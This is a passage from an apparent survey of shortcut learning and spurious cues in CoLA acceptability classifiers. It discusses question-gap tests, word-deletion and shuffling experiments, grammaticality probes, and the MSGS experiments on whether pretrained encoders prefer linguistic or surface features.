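Let $P$ be the distribution that the training sentences and their labels come from, and let $\ell(y, f(x))$ be the loss of a classifier $f$ on a sentence $x$ with label $y$. The expected loss of $f$ is

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(y, f(x))]$$

Suppose that $f$ and $g$ give the same output on every sentence outside some set $A$, and that $P$ never produces a sentence from $A$. Then $R_P(f) = R_P(g)$, and we cannot distinguish them with any amount of training or test data from $P$. On a distribution containing only sentences from $A$, $f$ may label every sentence correctly while $g$ labels every one incorrectly. The gap in cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, since the loss of $g$ grows without bound as the probability it assigns to the correct label approaches zero.

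Sentence types that are merely rare cause nearly the same problem. If a type makes up one sentence in 1,000, two classifiers that disagree only on that type differ in expected accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. A random test set of 530 sentences, the size of CoLA's in-domain test set, has a 59% chance of containing no such sentence ($0.999^{530} \approx 0.59$).

Geirhos and colleagues sort the possible rules into nested groups. Only some rules fit the training data, and some of those amount to memorising it, so they fail on new examples of the same kind. The rules that pass this ordinary test include the intended one and every shortcut, and only examples of a different kind can separate them. In their experiment with stars and moons, a network could pass the ordinary test by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. Their network relied on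 location. A convolutional network could not have done so, because it detects the same patterns everywhere in the picture, so which rule was learned depended on the network's design as well as on the data.

This scheme defines a shortcut rather broadly, as any rule that passes the ordinary test but fails on different data. A classifier might learn the correct rules for most constructions but nothing about ellipsis, and so fail on the sluicing article without relying on any spurious cue. A low score on new sentence types could therefore reflect either a spurious cue or a gap in what the classifier learned.

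### A question test that several rules pass

The CoLA paper itself contains a good example. To test whether classifiers understand questions, Warstadt and colleagues generated 260 pairs like this one:

- What did John fry?
- \*What did John fry the potato?

The word "what" stands for something missing later in the sentence, and linguists call the empty place a gap. The first question has a gap after "fry", where the object would normally be. In the second, "the potato" fills that place, so "what" has nothing to stand for. The intended rule is that a question word needs a gap.

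Cruder rules also get such pairs right. The good question has four words and the bad one has six, so a classifier could accept questions of up to five words. It could also accept questions that end in a verb. The last three sentences in this table were added to tell the rules apart.

| Sentence | A question word needs a gap | Up to five words | Ends in a verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did John fry? | Accept | Accept | Accept |
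| \*What did John fry the potato? | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| What did John fry on Tuesday? | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| \*What did John fry it? | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| \*What did John sleep? | Reject | Accept | Accept |

The length rule gets both "What did John fry on Tuesday?" and "\*What did John fry it?" wrong, so both are disambiguating examples for it. The verb rule gets the second right but fails on "\*What did John sleep?", because "sleep" takes no object and so there is no place for a gap. A small change to a rule can also change which sentences it gets wrong. With a limit of four words instead of five, the length rule would correctly reject "\*What did John fry it?", but for the wrong reason. Each new sentence type eliminates particular competing rules, and someone has to think of a competing rule before choosing a sentence that would show it is wrong.

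The network with the best CoLA score had an MCC of exactly 0 on this test, and none of the four networks trained on CoLA labels scored above 0.184. They had evidently not learned the gap rule, but they were not applying the length rule to these questions either, since that would have given a nearly perfect score. The language model with a cut-off reached 0.601, and Warstadt and colleagues conclude that it alone can reliably identify the link between a question word and its gap. The pairs do not fully support that conclusion, because part of the 0.601 may come from length. The language model scores a sentence by its most surprising word, adjusted for how common the word is, and longer sentences have more chances to contain a surprising word.

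Their test of verb alternations ("The bubble popped" but "\*The bubble blew") has a similar weakness. The form with an object is always acceptable, while the form without one is unacceptable for 55 of the 91 combinations of verb and object. A rule that ignores the verb and rejects every sentence without an object would get 146 of the 182 sentences right, with an MCC of 0.66. The best network in the paper scored 0.633, which is weak evidence that it distinguished verbs that alternate from verbs that don't.

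### A cue that matches 95% of the labels

Suppose a spurious cue matches the label in 95% of CoLA's 8,551 training sentences, equally often for acceptable and unacceptable ones, but in only 50% of sentences from a new source. Only the roughly 428 training sentences where the cue contradicts the label are evidence against it.

A classifier that relies only on the cue gets 95% of familiar sentences right. With 70% of the sentences acceptable, its MCC is 0.88. On CoLA it would outscore the linguistics students, who agreed with 86.1% of the labels on average. On the new source its accuracy is 50% and its MCC is 0. A large enough network could also memorise the 428 exceptions, which would raise its training accuracy to 100% but leave its accuracy at 95% on other familiar sentences and 50% on the new source.

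A mixed test hides most of the damage. If a share $q$ of the test sentences comes from the new source, the accuracy is

$$0.95(1-q) + 0.50q = 0.95 - 0.45q$$

With one new sentence in ten, the classifier still gets 90.5%, although it is only guessing on that tenth.

Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, formalise this kind of shift by splitting the input $x$ into core features $x^c$ and spurious features $x^s$. The core features have the same relation to the label in training and test, so $P_{\text{train}}(x^c \mid y) = P_{\text{test}}(x^c \mid y)$, but this equality does not hold for $x^s$. In their version of the star and moon images, location contradicted shape in 10% of the training pictures and 50% of the test pictures. A rule based on location alone would be 90% accurate on the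 training pictures and 50% accurate on the test pictures.

### Possible cues in CoLA

The cues that researchers have measured in CoLA are much weaker than this invented one. To test single words, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, deleted a given word from the sentences that contained it and measured how far the probability of the correct label fell under a BERT fine-tuned on CoLA. They measured the fall in bits, where one bit means that the probability halves.

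| Unacceptable sentences | Average fall | Acceptable sentences | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 2.74 | will | 0.27 |
| is | 2.66 | John | 0.17 |
| was | 2.31 | full stop | 0.01 |
| of | 2.31 | and | −0.04 |
| to | 1.97 | in | −0.05 |

Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that auxiliary verbs and prepositions are the strongest signs of an unacceptable sentence and that acceptable sentences have no strong signs. But deleting a word can make an unacceptable sentence acceptable. CoLA contains "\*Sue gave to Bill a book", which is acceptable without "to", so even a perfect classifier would change its answer when "to" is deleted. "Book" is a better candidate for a spurious cue because the sentence is still unacceptable without it.

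The small numbers for acceptable sentences are perhaps more worrying. Deleting "will" from "John will leave" should make the sentence unacceptable. But a fall of 0.27 bits would only lower the probability of "acceptable" from, say, 0.90 to 0.75, so this BERT seems to have failed to detect many missing words.

String probability also correlates weakly with the label. Warstadt and colleagues scored sentences with models that count two-, three- and four-word sequences in the British National Corpus, then fitted a cut-off to CoLA's labels. The in-domain MCCs were 0.094, 0.142 and 0.000 respectively, compared with 0.253 for the recurrent language model. Probability is only partly a spurious cue, because breaking a rule of grammar can itself make a sentence less probable.

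The style of a source can't be much of a shortcut by itself. In each of the 17 training publications, most sentences (59.2% to 84.5%) are acceptable. A classifier that identified every source perfectly but used no other information would be most accurate if it accepted every sentence, which would give an MCC of 0. Style could still affect the decision on a doubtful sentence.

The evidence that classifiers use sentence length as a cue is indirect. Warstadt and Bowman found that BERT did worse on longer sentences, and Mikhailov and colleagues found a slight, unstable decline in Russian. Mikhailov and colleagues also read 250 of Russian RoBERTa's mistakes, 50 from each of five length groups, and found that the mix of violations differed between groups. Sentences of 10 to 12 tokens included many difficult errors of agreement and argument structure, while those of 13 to 17 tokens included more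 machine-generated nonsense, which is easy to detect. So sentence type probably explains some of the effect of length. Both analyses measure how well classifiers do at each length, but length would be a cue only if longer sentences were more or less often unacceptable, which is a separate question.

None of these studies isolates word frequency. CoLA's restriction to fairly common words limits how much it could matter, but does not exclude it.

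### Word lists and shuffled sentences

Vocabulary alone is very unlikely to explain fine-tuned BERT's MCC of around 0.6 on CoLA. Warstadt and colleagues tested a bag-of-words model, which adds up the vectors of all the words in a sentence, ignores their order, and passes the sum to a small network trained on CoLA's labels. Its MCC was 0.063 in-domain and 0.096 out-of-domain, and its accuracy was about 50%, well below what accepting every sentence would give. A more powerful model might extract more from the same words, but the gap to BERT is very large. The result is also weak evidence against sentence length as the explanation, because a sum of vectors contains some information about how many words went into it.

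In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, another relative of BERT, on each of a set of tasks from the GLUE benchmark. They kept only development examples that the classifier had labelled correctly, with equal numbers for each label, so accuracy started at 100%. Then they shuffled the words of one sentence per example, singly or in chunks of two or three. The CoLA figures are averages over the three encoders and, for the first three changes, over ten random shuffles.

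| Change to the sentence | Accuracy against the original labels |
|---|---|
| Single words shuffled | 50.7% |
| Two-word chunks shuffled | 54.0% |
| Three-word chunks shuffled | 56.4% |
| Two nouns swapped | 71.8% |

The accuracy is near 50% because the classifiers confidently rejected almost every shuffled sentence, not because they were guessing. Answers were scored against the original labels, so a rejection counted as correct for the half of the sentences that were unacceptable before shuffling and as wrong for the other half, even though rejecting a scrambled sentence is right. On the other five classification tasks, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same, the classifiers kept 75% to 90% of their correct answers after the individual words were shuffled. CoLA classifiers thus depend on word order far more than classifiers for those tasks. The noun swap is harder to interpret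 because it leaves some sentences acceptable, such as "The dog chased the cat", but turns "John ate the apple" into "Apple ate the John". The original labels therefore cannot show which changes of answer were mistakes.

A classifier can be sensitive to word order without having learned the gap rule. If it rejected any sentence with an odd sequence of neighbouring words, it would also reject nearly all shuffled sentences, even when the chunks stay intact, because the words where two chunks meet would form an odd sequence. But that rule gives no obvious reason to reject "\*What did John fry the potato?", since "John fry the potato" is a normal sequence after "did".

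Geirhos and colleagues recommend not crediting a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain its results. They adapt this rule from Lloyd Morgan, a psychologist who warned against crediting animals with higher mental processes when simpler ones would explain their behaviour. On CoLA, word lists and short word sequences each predict the labels far too poorly to explain BERT's score adequately. But a combination of many weak cues and some real grammar could explain it, and the shuffling experiment cannot rule that out.

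### Whether every single-word correlation is spurious

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) make the much stronger claim that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. Film reviews with the word "amazing" are mostly positive, but the word can also occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader judges by how the words combine. They therefore define a competency problem as one in which no single feature $x_i$ gives any information about the label, so that with two labels $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$.

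Real datasets depart from this because people collect examples unevenly. In the model that Gardner and colleagues use, a person draws examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever word $i$ appears with label 0, the person discards the example with probability $r$ and draws again. Among the examples with the word that remain, the share with label 1 is

$$p(y=1 \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

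If $r$ is 0.5, the share is 67%, and it takes an $r$ of about 0.95 to produce a cue that matches 95% of the labels. Collecting more data in the same way leaves the share unchanged and only makes the bias easier to detect. To detect it, they compare the observed share $\hat{p}$ among $n$ examples with the expected share $p_0$:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

The same formula works for other features, such as a sentence's source. Because 71.3% of CoLA's in-domain sentences are acceptable, 71.3% is a better $p_0$ here than 50%. For the 233 sentences from the article on comparatives, of which 59.2% are acceptable, $z$ is about −4.1. For Miller's textbook, it is about 6.0. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for either value, yet knowing the source would not change the best guess about any sentence's label, since most sentences from both sources are acceptable.

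In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that calling a word spurious whenever it correlates with the label makes almost every word spurious. He builds a toy grammar in which each review consists of a food, a linking verb that may be negated, and an adjective. All three parts are uninformative about the label only if reviewers like each food equally and negate the verb in exactly half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones. If they negated it in 10% of both, the verb would give no information but the adjective still would. A larger grammar would have to meet many more such conditions, so in realistic data nearly every word correlates with the label to some degree.

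Eisenstein instead asks whether the label would change if someone changed the feature and left the rest of the text alone. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review positive, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. A correlation between a feature and the label is a threat when changing the feature would leave the label the same, and judging whether it would requires knowledge of the task.

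A word can also affect whether a sentence is acceptable without being correlated with the label. In CoLA's agreement test, "has" occurs equally often in good sentences ("My friend has to go") and bad ones ("\*My friends has to go"), but replacing it with "have" always reverses the label.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features from features that are necessary but not sufficient. A film director's name is irrelevant to whether a review is positive. The word "not" is often necessary, because removing it would change the answer, but it never determines the answer without its context. A classifier should ignore the name but use "not", and an acceptability classifier should likewise use "has".

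This makes testing harder. Researchers can check for reliance on an irrelevant feature by changing it and seeing whether the answer stays the same. To test a necessary feature, they have to change the context, which introduces other new features. Joshi and colleagues show the effect in language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers for this task tend to answer yes when the two sentences share most of their words. On high-overlap pairs where the correct answer was no, RoBERTa scored 93.6% on ordinary development examples but 56.2% on a specially built set with unfamiliar constructions. Some of its failures may therefore have come from the constructions rather than from reliance on overlap. Similarly, a classifier that rejects "What did John fry on Tuesday?" may be following the length rule or having trouble with "on Tuesday". Testing it on "John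 fried it on Tuesday" would help to distinguish the two.

A classifier may also not use a cue that is present in its training data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns in training texts and kept those that correlated reliably with a label. They then edited each pattern out of a text without changing the correct answer and measured whether the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. In language inference, BERT relied on nine of ten cues and RoBERTa on six. In a sentiment task, the classifiers relied on none. The nearest equivalent for CoLA is the word deletions by Ethayarajh and colleagues, but these researchers scored each shortened sentence against its original label, whether or not that label was still correct.

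## What the encoder knows before fine-tuning and which features it prefers

An encoder can contain the information a grammatical rule requires and still produce a classifier that ignores the rule. In this research, a feature is any property of a sentence, such as containing an adjective or beginning with "the". An encoder has a feature if a simple classifier can read it from the encoder's vectors. It prefers one feature to another if, after fine-tuning on sentences where both predict the labels equally well, the classifier follows the first whenever the two disagree. Experiments suggest that pretrained networks acquire many grammatical features early but start to prefer them only after far more pretraining.

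### How much CoLA's labels teach

Warstadt and colleagues measured how CoLA scores depend on the amount of training data. They trained classifiers on random samples of 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 CoLA sentences and on all 8,551, with 20 runs for each size, and tested them on the whole development set. They used their best recurrent network as the encoder and kept its weights frozen. The MCC rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of sentences, apart from a small dip between 1,000 and 3,000 that probably came from the random sampling. They found that as few as 300 sentences were enough to learn much of what the classifiers learned from CoLA. They concluded that a classifier trained on CoLA mainly learns to use grammatical knowledge the encoder already has, and learns few new facts about acceptability.

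The frozen weights support this reading, because the labels could change only how the classifier used the encoder's vectors. So does the small amount of information in the labels. If 70% of sentences are acceptable, a label carries on average

$$-0.7\log_2 0.7 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 \approx 0.88 \text{ bits}$$

Three hundred labels therefore carry about 264 bits, the size of a 33-character text file. That is far too little to specify the grammar of English, so most of the grammar these classifiers used must have come from the earlier training on ordinary text.

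The other 8,251 sentences still helped. On an exactly logarithmic curve, going from 300 sentences to 8,551 adds about three times as much to the score as going from 100 to 300, and Warstadt and colleagues expected ten times more data to improve the score significantly further. We also can't tell from the curve which knowledge the classifiers used. Three hundred examples may be enough to find either a grammatical feature in the vectors or a shallow one that fits most of the labels.

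### Grammaticality in the vectors of pretrained models

In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim looked for grammaticality directly in the vectors of 25 pretrained language models, with 14 million to 14 billion weights. They used a mass-mean probe, one of the simplest classifiers possible. It takes the vector that a model computes for the last token of each sentence, usually the full stop, and averages these vectors separately for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

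$$\theta = \mu^1 - \mu^0$$

Here $\mu^1$ is the average for grammatical sentences and $\mu^0$ the average for ungrammatical ones. For a new sentence with vector $x$, the probe computes

$$g(x) = \sigma(\theta^{T}x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta^{T}x}}$$

and labels the sentence grammatical if the result is above 0.5, which happens exactly when $\theta^{T}x$ is positive. Before this step, Li and Kim subtract the overall mean from all vectors, so that zero is a sensible dividing line.

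Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. If the averages are (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.6, −0.2), then $\theta$ is their difference, (1.2, 0.4). A sentence with the vector (0.5, −0.3) gets 1.2 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48, so $g(x)$ is about 0.62 and the probe classifies it as acceptable. This procedure doesn't adjust weights step by step, so the probe has little room to learn a complicated rule of its own.

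Li and Kim fitted the probe on LI-Adger, a collection of examples from linguistics articles and a syntax textbook, and tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of generated minimal pairs. They counted the probe as successful on a set if it was significantly more accurate than probes fitted to shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points. The number of sets on which it succeeded ranged from 9 (13.4%) for the smallest model to 63 (94.0%) for one of the largest, Qwen3-14B. For every model except the smallest, it succeeded on at least 27 sets.

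Across the five models with the strongest signals, the English probes that met this standard were right 66.6% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The direction is detectable in most models, but it would make a poor acceptability classifier on its own.

The direction also carries over between grammatical phenomena. Li and Kim fitted probes on one BLiMP set at a time and tested them on others, for example fitting on sentences with "any" and testing on verb agreement. Leaving out all tests on the same phenomenon lowered the success rate at the last token by only 2.2 points on average. Accuracy was 6.6 points higher within a phenomenon than across phenomena, so the vectors seem to contain both a general signal and more specific ones. The signal appeared at the word that made the sentence ungrammatical, and probes on the word just before it did not detect it.

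A probe like this could be detecting some other property that usually accompanies grammaticality. Li and Kim tested several candidates:

- **String probability.** They fitted probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, taken from the extreme fifths of the data. A probe that had picked up probability would then make systematic mistakes, but the largest average loss of accuracy in any model was 3.2 points.
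- **Plausibility.** Probes fitted on plausible sentences were on average only 1.1 points less accurate on sentences describing impossible events.
- **Other properties, such as truth and ease of imagining.** Grammaticality probes succeeded on 11.2% of tests for these properties, compared with 55.9% of tests on grammatical contrasts.

The 11.2% means that the direction contains some information besides grammaticality. To remove it, they computed a direction $\phi$ for the other properties in the same way and subtracted the part of $\theta$ that lies along it:

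$$\theta_\phi = \theta - \frac{\theta\cdot\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert^2}\,\phi$$

The corrected probes detected grammaticality almost as well as before. When Li and Kim instead subtracted a direction averaged from other grammaticality probes, the probes lost this ability, which shows that the method can remove a signal when it targets the right direction.

All 25 models are decoder-only, meaning they predict each word from the words to its left, and Li and Kim did not fine-tune them. The results therefore apply to BERT and RoBERTa only by analogy. They make it plausible that a network pretrained on ordinary text can separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences without acceptability labels, but they do not show that a classifier fine-tuned on CoLA would use that separation.

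### Features that a classifier leaves unused

*Pole or Vector?* (Shuvo, Antor and colleagues, 2026) shows directly that a classifier can miss information that is present in an encoder's vectors. In Bangla, *likhe phello* can mean that someone finished writing, although its second verb on its own means "threw". The same two verbs can also describe separate acts of writing and throwing. The researchers trained probes on the frozen vectors of five encoders to tell the two uses apart. In most of their sentence pairs, the form of the word before the second verb is enough to identify the use. They therefore wrote 74 hard pairs in which that word has the same form in both sentences and only the wider context shows which use is meant.

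The table gives accuracies; guessing would score 50%. The last column gives the accuracies of copies of the encoders with random weights, which have learned nothing from text.

| Encoder | Ordinary pairs | Hard pairs, probe trained on ordinary pairs | Hard pairs, probe trained on other hard pairs | Same, with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BanglaBERT | 97% | 64% | 93% | 51% |
| Multilingual BERT | 93% | 59% | 80% | 51% |
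| MuRIL | 96% | 54% | 91% | 49% |
| XLM-R (base) | 95% | 61% | 85% | 56% |
| XLM-R (large) | 95% | 55% | 86% | 60% |

The encoders' representations contained the information needed for the hard pairs, since probes trained on other hard pairs could recover it. Probes trained on ordinary pairs mostly relied on other information. They used more than the form of the preceding word, which alone gives only 66% accuracy on the ordinary test pairs. The choice of layer also caused part of the failure. Shuvo and colleagues had picked the layer that worked best on ordinary pairs, and picking it based on the hard pairs instead raised the accuracy of four of the five transferred probes to between 72% and 80%.

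Fine-tuned encoders can likewise contain information that they don't use well. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) compared versions of ModernBERT, a newer encoder, fine-tuned to recognise authors. One version performed about four times as well as another, yet linear probes recovered features such as word length and punctuation equally well from both. The paper attributes the difference in performance to how the versions used these features. However, recognising authors is a different task from judging acceptability, and linear probes could have missed other differences between the versions.

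### Structural and linear rules in BERT

To find out which features a network will prefer during fine-tuning, which probes cannot reveal, researchers train it on data deliberately chosen to fit more than one rule. They then test it on examples where those rules give different answers. Linguists call this the poverty of the stimulus design, after Chomsky's argument about children. Children hear mostly simple questions such as "Has the cat gone?", which fit several rules, yet they all arrive at a rule based on sentence structure.

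Warstadt and Bowman (2020), in *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, applied this design to the large version of BERT. One of their four tasks concerns yes-or-no questions about statements with two auxiliary verbs. The training data contains pairs like these:

- Has the man who is going seen the cat?
- \*Is the man who going has seen the cat?

The structural rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause to the front. In the underlying statement, "The man who is going has seen the cat", that auxiliary is also the last one, so a linear rule that moves the last auxiliary gives the same answers. The two rules disagree on the test sentences, where the extra clause comes at the end:

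- Has the man seen the cat who is going?
- \*Is the man has seen the cat who going?

Moving the last auxiliary would produce the unacceptable question. Warstadt and Bowman generated 10,000 training sentences for each task from templates and fine-tuned BERT 20 times, changing only the random starting weights of the output layer. They counted a test pair as correct only if BERT classified both sentences correctly, so random guessing would score 25%.

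| Task | Structural rule | Linear rule | Median share of test pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Move the main clause's auxiliary | Move the last auxiliary | Over 99% |
| Reflexives | "Himself" needs a matching noun in the right structural position | A matching noun comes earlier | Over 92% |
| Tense | The embedded clause's verb is in the past tense | The first verb is in the past tense | Over 99% |
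| "Any" | "Any" needs a negation in the right structural position | A negation comes earlier | About 0% |

BERT's answers matched the structural rule in three of the four tasks. All 20 runs exceeded 99% on questions. Results on reflexives were less consistent, and some runs got only about half of the test pairs right despite doing well on the training templates.

On questions and reflexives, BERT could have relied on a rule of English that it learned in pretraining. The tense task is especially informative because speakers never need to sort sentences by the tense of an embedded verb. BERT is therefore unlikely to have learned that rule in pretraining and more probably formed it from the ambiguous training data. This suggests that BERT has a general preference for structure as well as knowledge of particular English rules.

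BERT did not follow the expected linear rule for "any" either. Six of the 20 runs classified the test sentences consistently, and they separated sentences with "any" near the end from the rest. The data doesn't show whether they used a linear rule about position or a structural one about the main clause. Human judgments are also an uncertain standard here, since people often miss the error in sentences like "\*Kids who won't see the cats get any dogs."

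Success on the other three tasks could in principle come from some unexamined surface rule. Warstadt and Bowman ruled out one candidate, that "who" directly followed by an auxiliary signals a good question, by including good questions without that sequence. They also estimated how likely a coincidence would be. If a surface rule had a 1 in 4 chance of matching the structural answers in each task, it would match them in at least three of four tasks with probability

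$$4\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^3\tfrac{3}{4} + \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^4 = \tfrac{13}{256} \approx 5\%$$

The figure depends on their assumption that all four ways of classifying a pair are equally likely, which nobody can check. A stronger test would compare BERT with an identical network without pretraining, but they left that for later work.

### The Mixed Signals Generalization Set

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) extended the design in *Learning Which Features Matter* to ask how much pretraining an encoder needs before it prefers grammatical features. Their dataset, the Mixed Signals Generalization Set (MSGS), combines four linguistic features with five surface features.

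| Feature | Sentence that has it | Sentence that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Linguistic** | | |
| Main verb ends in "-ing" | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |
| Contains an adjective | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
| Contains an irregular past-tense verb | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
| Uses the control construction, in which the subject is also the one who is "eager" | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
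| **Surface** | | |
| Contains "the" | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
| Begins with "the" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
| "The" comes before "a" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
| Exceeds a set length | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
| Capitalises every word | The Cat Chased a Mouse. | The cat chased a mouse. |

Each of the 20 combinations is a separate task. Suppose a task pairs "contains an adjective" with "contains 'the'". In the ambiguous training data, sentences like "The old dog slept" have label 1 and sentences like "A dog slept" have label 0, so either feature alone predicts every label. The test then uses sentences like "An old dog slept" and "The dog slept", which have only one of the two features. The actual sentences are longer and stranger, such as "These men weren't hating that this person who sang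 tunes destroyed the vase."

The linguistic bias score is the MCC between the classifier's answers and the labels that the linguistic feature would give on the disambiguating sentences. A score of 1 means that the classifier always follows the linguistic feature, and −1 means that it always follows the surface feature. If the two classes are equally common and the errors are spread evenly between them, a score of $s$ means that the classifier follows the linguistic feature on a share $(1+s)/2$ of the sentences, so −0.4 corresponds to 30%. A score near 0 is harder to interpret, because it can come from guessing, from switching between the two features or from some third rule. When scores are averaged over several runs, an average near 0 can also come from some runs scoring close to 1 and others close to −1.

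A classifier might also follow the surface feature because the encoder has no usable information about the linguistic one. To check for this, MSGS includes nine control tasks, one for each feature, in which only that feature predicts the label. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues discarded results for any combination of encoder and learning rate that scored below 0.7 on the relevant control. They also used different templates for training and testing, and different words where a feature depends on particular words, so that a classifier could not pass just by recognising a familiar template.

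### Early features and late preferences

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words from Wikipedia and self-published books. They compared these with the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They did 3,471 fine-tuning runs across all tasks and settings.

Most models scored close to 1 on most control tasks, where only one feature predicted the labels, even after little pretraining. The exceptions were adjectives and the control construction, on which models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly. But when a surface feature predicted the labels equally well, all 12 new models mostly relied on it. Only RoBERTa-base tended to use the linguistic features, and it still used the surface feature much of the time. A model pretrained on 100 million words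 could therefore recognise all four linguistic features and still not use them when a surface feature also predicted the labels.

Real training data usually contains some sentences that contradict a spurious cue. To imitate this, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with sentences on which only the linguistic feature gave the correct label. They call this inoculation. With 10,000 training sentences, that means replacing 10, 30 or 100.

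| Words in pretraining | Tendency without inoculation | Inoculation at which the linguistic feature took over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | Takeover still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion (RoBERTa-base) | Mixed, more often linguistic | Already under way at 0% |

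Individual tasks differed from these overall tendencies. When the irregular past tense competed with capitalisation, the models with 100 million and 1 billion words needed the full 1% inoculation before they reliably followed the verb, while RoBERTa-base needed only 0.1%, or 10 sentences. Models adopted capitalisation most readily of the surface features, followed by the presence of "the" and the order of "the" and "a". Most models followed the linguistic feature over sentence length even without inoculation, which gives some reason to doubt that length is a major shortcut for encoders fine-tuned on CoLA.

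Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues attribute the late change to the amount of pretraining text. The comparison is fairly clean among the models trained on 10 million to 1 billion words, since they are all the same size. The 1-million-word models are smaller, with 45 million weights instead of 125 million, so size may explain part of their weakness. RoBERTa-base was also trained on news and web pages that were not in the other models' training text. The kind of text therefore changed along with the amount between 1 billion and 30 billion words, where the overall preference changed. Which feature a model prefers in a given task also depends partly on how easily a classifier can extract each one.

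### Later results with MSGS

Later researchers often found a stronger preference for surface features. The 2023 BabyLM Challenge, a competition to pretrain language models on at most 100 million words, used five of the control tasks and six of the ambiguous ones. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that scores on the ambiguous tasks were largely negative. The table shows three of the models. Llama 2 is a decoder with 70 billion weights. ELC-BERT, introduced in *Not all layers are equally as important* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023), is an encoder that changes BERT's design so that each layer receives a weighted mixture of all earlier layers' outputs.

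| Linguistic feature against surface feature | RoBERTa-base | Llama 2 | ELC-BERT (100 million words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control construction against "the" | 0.46 | 0.93 | −0.51 |
| Control construction against order of "the" and "a" | −0.58 | 0.23 | −0.46 |
| "-ing" on main verb against "the" | −0.95 | −0.77 | 0.71 |
| "-ing" on main verb against order of "the" and "a" | −0.94 | −0.96 | 0.97 |
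| Adjective against "the" | 0.36 | −0.19 | 0.46 |
| Adjective against order of "the" and "a" | −0.57 | −0.74 | −0.53 |
| Average | −0.37 | −0.24 | 0.10 |

RoBERTa-base's average of −0.37 seems to contradict the 2020 result. Part of the difference arises because the challenge left out sentence length, the surface feature the models had relied on least. But the results also conflict on a single task. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues had singled out RoBERTa-base's preference for the form of a verb over the presence of "the", yet it scored −0.95 on that task in the challenge. The organisers had removed sentences with rare words and used their own fine-tuning settings, either of which might have affected the outcome.

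The challenge's summary table gives RoBERTa-base an MSGS score of 0.24 because it averages the ambiguous tasks with the controls. A reader who saw only that figure would mistake a preference for surface features for a preference for linguistic ones. *Mini Minds* (2023), a paper on small models from the challenge, reports the same contrast, with scores above 0.9 on most controls and lower scores on ambiguous tasks.

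*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) concludes from the challenge that a model can hardly acquire a linguistic bias from less than 100 million words, and notes that later rounds dropped MSGS. ELC-BERT's positive average at 100 million words suggests that there is no fixed minimum amount of text and that the network's design also matters. Its scores ranged from −0.53 to 0.97, so the average is a poor guide to any one pair of features.

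Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024), in *More Room for Language*, tested encoders on all 20 combinations, with 20 runs for each. The smaller original version of BERT scored −0.10 on average, and an encoder of similar size that they had pretrained on about 400 million words scored −0.47. The two were much closer on BLiMP, where a model only has to give the acceptable sentence of each pair the higher probability, at 85.6% and 82.9%. Two encoders can therefore recognise acceptable sentences almost equally well and still differ considerably in the features they prefer during fine-tuning. The exact size of that difference is uncertain. The second encoder's score moved from −0.47 to −0.40 after a technical change that was not supposed to affect it, and Samuel and colleagues suspect that the high variation of MSGS results was the cause.

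### What template-made tasks can say about CoLA

These preference experiments used generated sentences rather than CoLA's training data. A surface feature predicted all or nearly all of the labels, which could make shortcuts look more common than they are. The cues researchers have measured in CoLA are weak, and even the invented 95% cue discussed earlier would leave 5% of the training sentences as counterexamples. In the inoculation experiments, the largest share of counterexamples was 1%, and that was enough to change the preference of every group of models except those with the least pretraining. If a linguistic feature explained all of CoLA's labels, an encoder like RoBERTa-base would probably learn it despite such a cue.

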